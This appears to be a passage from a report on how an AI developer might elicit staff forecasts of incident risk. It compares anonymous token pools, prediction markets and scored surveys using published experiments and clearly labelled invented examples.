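| Hide some totals | People keep to their own view | People move towards totals, more so when named | Reasonable learning from others |
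| Give evidence to a random few | Tokens move as far as the evidence justifies | Private estimates move but tokens don't | Disbelief, leaks to colleagues |
| Make random trades | Prices return in both directions | Only the awkward direction gets corrected | Limited budgets, cost of lowering prices |
| Match trades with records | Trades follow access to evidence | Trades follow managers' statements | People choose what they read |
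| Ask secretly about holding back | Few people admit it | Many people admit it | Large random error, lack of self-knowledge |

With 20 people, the developer should start with the tests that use named and anonymous allocations, hidden totals, and random evidence, since it can run all three at once on the same questions.

Here is an invented case. The developer has 30 customers whose installations each have a public baseline of 10% for a minor incident in the next six months. Outside reviewers have read a monitoring report on each one, and judge that it justifies 20%. The engineers who look after the installations have the reports, but none of the 20 participants does. The operator mixes these questions with others whose reports are reassuring, so that nobody can guess what a report contains before reading it. For each question, a random half of the participants receive the report. Each participant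 answers ten of the 30 questions under each of three conditions, and the average number of tokens on an incident is:

| Condition (invented results) | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, totals hidden | 10 | 17 |
| Anonymous, totals shown | 10 | 13 |
| Named, totals hidden | 9 | 11 |

The report raises the average allocation by 7 tokens when participants are anonymous and can't see the totals, but by only 2 when the head of department will see their names. Each average comes from 100 allocations, so the difference of 5 tokens has a standard error of about 1, or somewhat more if people react differently from one another. Carelessness among anonymous participants is unlikely to explain the difference, because without the report they place almost the same number of tokens as named participants. The staff evidently understood the reports but left most of what they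 learned out of their allocations when a manager could see them.

Showing the totals cuts the effect of the report from 7 tokens to 3. Payoffs don't explain this drop, because a participant who thinks the probability is 20% and sees a price near 10% has a reason to buy more claims on an incident. Informed participants apparently give less weight to what they have read when an uninformed majority disagrees. They do so even when no names are shown, which suggests herding more than fear.

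The 7 tokens are still fewer than the 10 the reviewers thought justified. Some participants may doubt the reports, and some may doubt the operator's promise of anonymity. A secret question about whether they held back could help separate these explanations.

The developer now has good reason to hide both names and totals in its next exercise, and to suspect that its earlier, named exercises understated the risk. But it shouldn't add 5 points to the old prices, because these questions were about minor incidents at customers' sites. Staff may understate the risk much more when asked whether next month's launch will go wrong.

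## Whether tokens do better than asking directly

Instead of running a token exercise, an organiser could ask the same 20 people for their probabilities, combine the answers with a formula and pay for accuracy once the panel has ruled. Forecasters call this a prediction poll. Researchers have compared polls with markets in laboratory experiments on coin flips and in a large forecasting tournament on world politics, but these comparisons did not cover AI incidents.

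### Groups of three

*Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008) tested four mechanisms on groups of only three students. In the easy task, the experimenters randomly chose one of two coins, one that landed heads 20% of the time and one that did so 40% of the time. Each student privately saw two to four flips of the chosen coin, and the group forecast another flip. The hard task used three coins in an unknown order, two of which tended to land the same way as each other. The students had to give probabilities for all eight combinations of heads and tails.

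Three of the mechanisms were a double auction (bids and offers), a pool and a logarithmic market maker. The fourth was an iterated poll based on the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Each student gave a probability for every outcome, saw the group's average and answered again, for five rounds. Everyone then received the same payment, which was higher if the final average had given a high probability to what happened.

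This table shows how far, on average, each mechanism's forecast was from the forecast someone would make after seeing all the flips. Zero is a perfect match.

| Mechanism | Two outcomes | Eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| Pool | 0.295 | 0.605 |
| Market maker | 0.419 | 0.527 |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |

With two outcomes, the poll and the double auction were practically tied. With eight, the poll clearly beat the double auction and the pool, but its lead over the market maker could have been luck. Each average covers 32 rounds but only four groups, so one confused student could spoil a quarter of the rounds. *Prediction markets* (2010), the published version, also concludes that the poll beats the double auction when information is complex.

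Healy and colleagues give several reasons for the poll's success. Its members all earned the same amount, so they gained nothing by misleading one another. Only 3 people in the poll moved away from the best forecast before moving towards it, compared with 14 in the double auction and 12 in the pool. The poll also paid people to take part, as the market maker did, whereas nobody bought a ticket in 9 of the pool's 32 hard rounds. In the double auction, three people had to watch eight prices at once. They made about half as many trades per minute as with two claims, and they mispriced even the two outcomes whose probabilities didn't depend on anyone's private flips. Finally, averaging limited the effect of any one bad forecast.

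With eight outcomes, the poll still usually did worse than a forecast based only on public information. It beat that forecast in 31% of rounds, the pool did so in 4%, and the double auction never did.

The invented exercise has three outcomes, so it is closer to the easy task, where the mechanism mattered less. Paying everyone for the group's average also works less well with 20 people. Suppose Ines believes 10% and expects her 19 colleagues to stay at 2%. If she states 10%, the average rises only to 2.4%. She would expect to earn the most by stating 100%, which would raise the average to 6.9%. A developer should therefore pay each person for their own forecast.

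Other laboratory results favour markets. Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) gave participants different parts of the information needed to value an asset, and prices in a double auction clearly beat the mean and median of individual estimates. But *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (2020) failed to replicate a classic 1988 experiment in which markets had combined scattered information. The laboratory evidence doesn't show that either method is better in general.

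### Thousands of forecasters

The largest comparison comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* covers two seasons, in which the researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls and asked them about 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls, but polls of teams beat the markets once the researchers combined the answers statistically. *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, a Scientific American article by one of the researchers, reports that polls reduced errors by 10% to 20%. The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

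The statistical method gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with a good record. It then pushed the average p away from 50%, using the formula

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

with a above 1. The reasoning is that averages are too cautious, because each person leaves out what the others know.

This method is a poor choice for a developer forecasting rare incidents. With a = 1.5, a value the researchers used for ordinary teams in a later season, an average of 2% becomes 0.3%. That moves the forecast the wrong way if most people's answers don't take into account a worrying log like Ines's. Weighting people by their records would favour anyone who always bets against an incident, as would letting budgets accumulate. Their records on about twenty events that happen more often would be a better guide.

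Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, examined whether it matters more whom an organiser asks or how. They compared people who had finished in the top 2% of an earlier season with a crowd three times as large, on 136 questions. The scores below are Brier scores that count both "yes" and "no", so they run from 0 (perfect) to 2:

| | Top forecasters | Everyone else |
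|---|---|---|
| Market maker | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.215 (404 people) |
| Team poll, weighted | 0.156 (139 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |

Using top forecasters improved the score by about 0.045. Using polls instead of markets improved it by about 0.015, which could have been chance. Even a simple average of about two dozen top forecasters scored 0.176, better than either large crowd. Most of the top forecasters had not been randomly assigned to a method, so comparing their poll with their market is less reliable than comparing top forecasters with ordinary crowds.

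In another season, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,300 people to a double auction or a market maker. The market maker scored 0.211 and the double auction 0.245 (lower is better), and the double auction tended to do worst on questions with few traders. This supports using a market maker for a group of 20, although a typical question in the tournament had more than 70 traders.

These scores don't show which method is best at very low probabilities. If the true chance of an incident is 0.2%, a forecaster who answers 2% is wrong by a factor of ten, but their Brier score will on average be only 0.0006 worse than that of someone who answers 0.2%. That is about a twentieth of the difference between polls and markets in the table. Atanasov and colleagues list rare events as a subject for future work.

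### Asking traders what they believe

An organiser doesn't have to choose between the two methods. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, studied 535 traders who had to state a probability every time they placed an order. The same people, looking at the same prices, therefore produced two forecasts for each of 113 events:

| Forecast | Brier score, from 0 to 2 |
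|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| Recent beliefs, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Average of that figure and the price | 0.210 |

Adding the traders' beliefs to the price reduced its error by 7.5%, which is unlikely to be luck. The traders evidently knew things that the price did not reflect. But combining the two was no better on average than using the processed beliefs alone, so the study is stronger evidence for asking traders their beliefs than for running a market.

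Much of the simple average's poor score came from counting old answers, which wouldn't be a problem in a week-long exercise. Stated beliefs were most useful early on, when the outcome was months away, as it would be for the developer. Collecting them for only the first 30 days of each question would have produced about half the improvement.

Dana and colleagues point out that their participants, unlike Ines, had no reason to misstate their beliefs. The study also had no very small groups, and nobody's pay depended on accuracy, so it can't show whether rewards would make frightened employees more honest.

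A simple calculation is also worth trying before asking anyone. *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), as Dana and colleagues summarise it, found that betting markets on American football had only a tiny advantage over opinion polls, and that very simple statistical models came close to the markets in several fields. A developer's equivalent of such a model is a public baseline calculated from past incident rates.

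### Why companies stop running markets

In 2021, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland advised the lending company Upstart against adopting an internal prediction market, in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*. They listed more than two dozen well-known companies that had tried one, but found that most had used it only briefly. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when its collaboration with academics did, and Google's first market seems to have ended when its main supporters left. They were much more confident that companies drop these markets than they were about the reasons.

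They think academic papers exaggerate the benefits, partly because researchers are rewarded for promising results and rarely explain why they moved on. The accuracy gains at Intel and Hewlett-Packard were indeed modest. Questions that would help managers are also hard to write, markets distract employees, and having public winners and losers can damage morale. If 20 employees paid $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a market, their time costs between $1,000 and $40,000.

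Yagudin and colleagues doubt that small prizes will get the truth from someone who can't otherwise get managers to listen. They think a company where this happens has a deeper problem, though they accept that betting anonymously might be less risky than speaking up. A developer should take the criticism seriously, because asking staff to allocate tokens can't replace a working channel for safety warnings.

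They disagreed about what to do next. Sempere argued that if markets were as good as advertised, companies such as Google and Microsoft would already rely on them. Yagudin thought companies ignore plenty of good management techniques, but worried about the effect on the company's culture. Lifland suggested trying the Delphi method on a few harmless questions first and moving to a small market only if that went well. All three also belonged to a forecasting consultancy that the review lists among the alternatives, so they were not entirely neutral.

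Their evidence is mostly about markets open to a whole company, with new questions all the time. It applies less to 20 people answering three questions twice a year, which a developer can easily try and abandon if it doesn't help. Most trials lapsed, but that isn't decisive either, since most new management methods fail and the few successes may be more informative. But managers rarely used even Google's second, much larger market, so the developer should decide which choice the forecast will inform before collecting any answers.

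### How experts estimate AI risks today

The best-known recent efforts to estimate the probability of harm from AI ask experts directly. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs a panel called LEAP that repeatedly surveys more than 300 experts, along with forecasters with excellent records and members of the public. Most of its questions are about AI's progress and effects on society, so the panel is a better model for tracking opinion than for estimating one company's risk.

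The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is closer to what a developer needs. It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4% if companies and governments also adopted certain safeguards.

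Nobody will be able to check a 1.5% annual risk for decades, but the conditions are easier to check. Most of the experts expected AI to reach the virology threshold only after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. A developer can likewise ask experts about both a rare harm and the earlier developments that would make it more likely. Experts who misjudge those developments may still be right about the harm, but the organiser has a reason to question their estimates sooner.

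The format of the answer matters too. In an earlier experiment, the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people gave a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of other rare events. Specialists may be swayed less, but this gap is far larger than any difference between polls and markets. It is another reason to show odds beside percentages, in a survey as well as on a token page, and to test any examples on a few colleagues first.

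SaferAI, a French non-profit, uses experts' estimates in its risk models. Its *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine kinds of cyberattack and divides each into steps. In a Delphi study, experts estimated how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change factors such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. SaferAI also had AI models play the part of experts, then ran simulations to combine the estimates and their uncertainty. This method is a more elaborate version of the severity ladder, with the further limitation that it can't include attacks nobody has thought of.

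### Choosing tokens, a survey or both

Tokens and surveys differ most when one person knows much more than the rest. If Ines puts the probability of a serious incident at 10% and her 19 colleagues put it at 2%, the survey average is 2.4%. In the invented pool, if her colleagues had split their tokens 90%, 8% and 2%, with the 2% on a serious incident, Ines could maximise her expected winnings by placing about 53 of her 100 tokens on that outcome, raising its share of all tokens to 4.5%. She has more influence in the pool because she can bet heavily where she disagrees, but a colleague who was confident and wrong could do the same.

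A survey is enough when people know roughly the same things, or when the organiser can ask them what evidence they have. It also suits probabilities far below 1%, since anyone can write "1 in 5,000". The organiser can grade each answer with a proper scoring rule and use an outside operator to hide respondents' names from managers. The rewards can be at least as strong as in a token exercise.

Tokens are a better choice than a survey when a few unidentified people may have most of the evidence, or when the estimate has to be updated for months as news arrives. Participants also need to understand the payoffs and be willing to bet against colleagues. If either condition isn't met, the organiser will get better information from a survey.

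The times below are rough estimates for three questions. They include reading the definitions but not the work of the organiser or the settlement panel.

| Situation | Method | Time per person | Total for 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People share most of their evidence, or the risk is far below 1% | Anonymous scored survey | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| There are many related outcomes to forecast | Anonymous poll with several rounds | 45 minutes | 15 hours |
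| A few unidentified people may know much more | Pool with a sealed first round and a second round | 1 hour | 20 hours |
| A launch decision depends on the answer | Survey, then pool | 1 hour 15 minutes | 25 hours |
| The forecast must respond to news for six months | Market maker, with 10 minutes' attention a week | 5 hours 20 minutes | 107 hours |

At $50 to $500 an hour, staff time for the survey and pool together would cost $1,250 to $12,500. The market maker would cost about $5,300 to $53,000, so it makes sense only if somebody will act on changes in the price.

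Both the survey and the pool are worth running for the invented developer's launch. The operator should collect the survey probabilities first, because people who have already placed tokens may give probabilities that match their placements. After settlement, a coin toss can decide whether the survey or the pool pays out, so that nobody uses one to insure against a loss in the other.

The survey should supply the main figure. The pool's price of 2% was compatible with an average belief anywhere from 0.04% to 5.6%, whereas 20 written probabilities show the average and how far people disagree. If three people write 15% and the rest write 1%, the developer can ask everyone for anonymous evidence before it approves the launch. The pool's price is a useful check on the survey. A price well above the survey average may only mean that a few worried people bet heavily, as the pool encourages. When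 most people are calm and a few are worried, the payoffs are less likely to explain a price well below the average, so the developer should find out whether the worried few were afraid to place their tokens.
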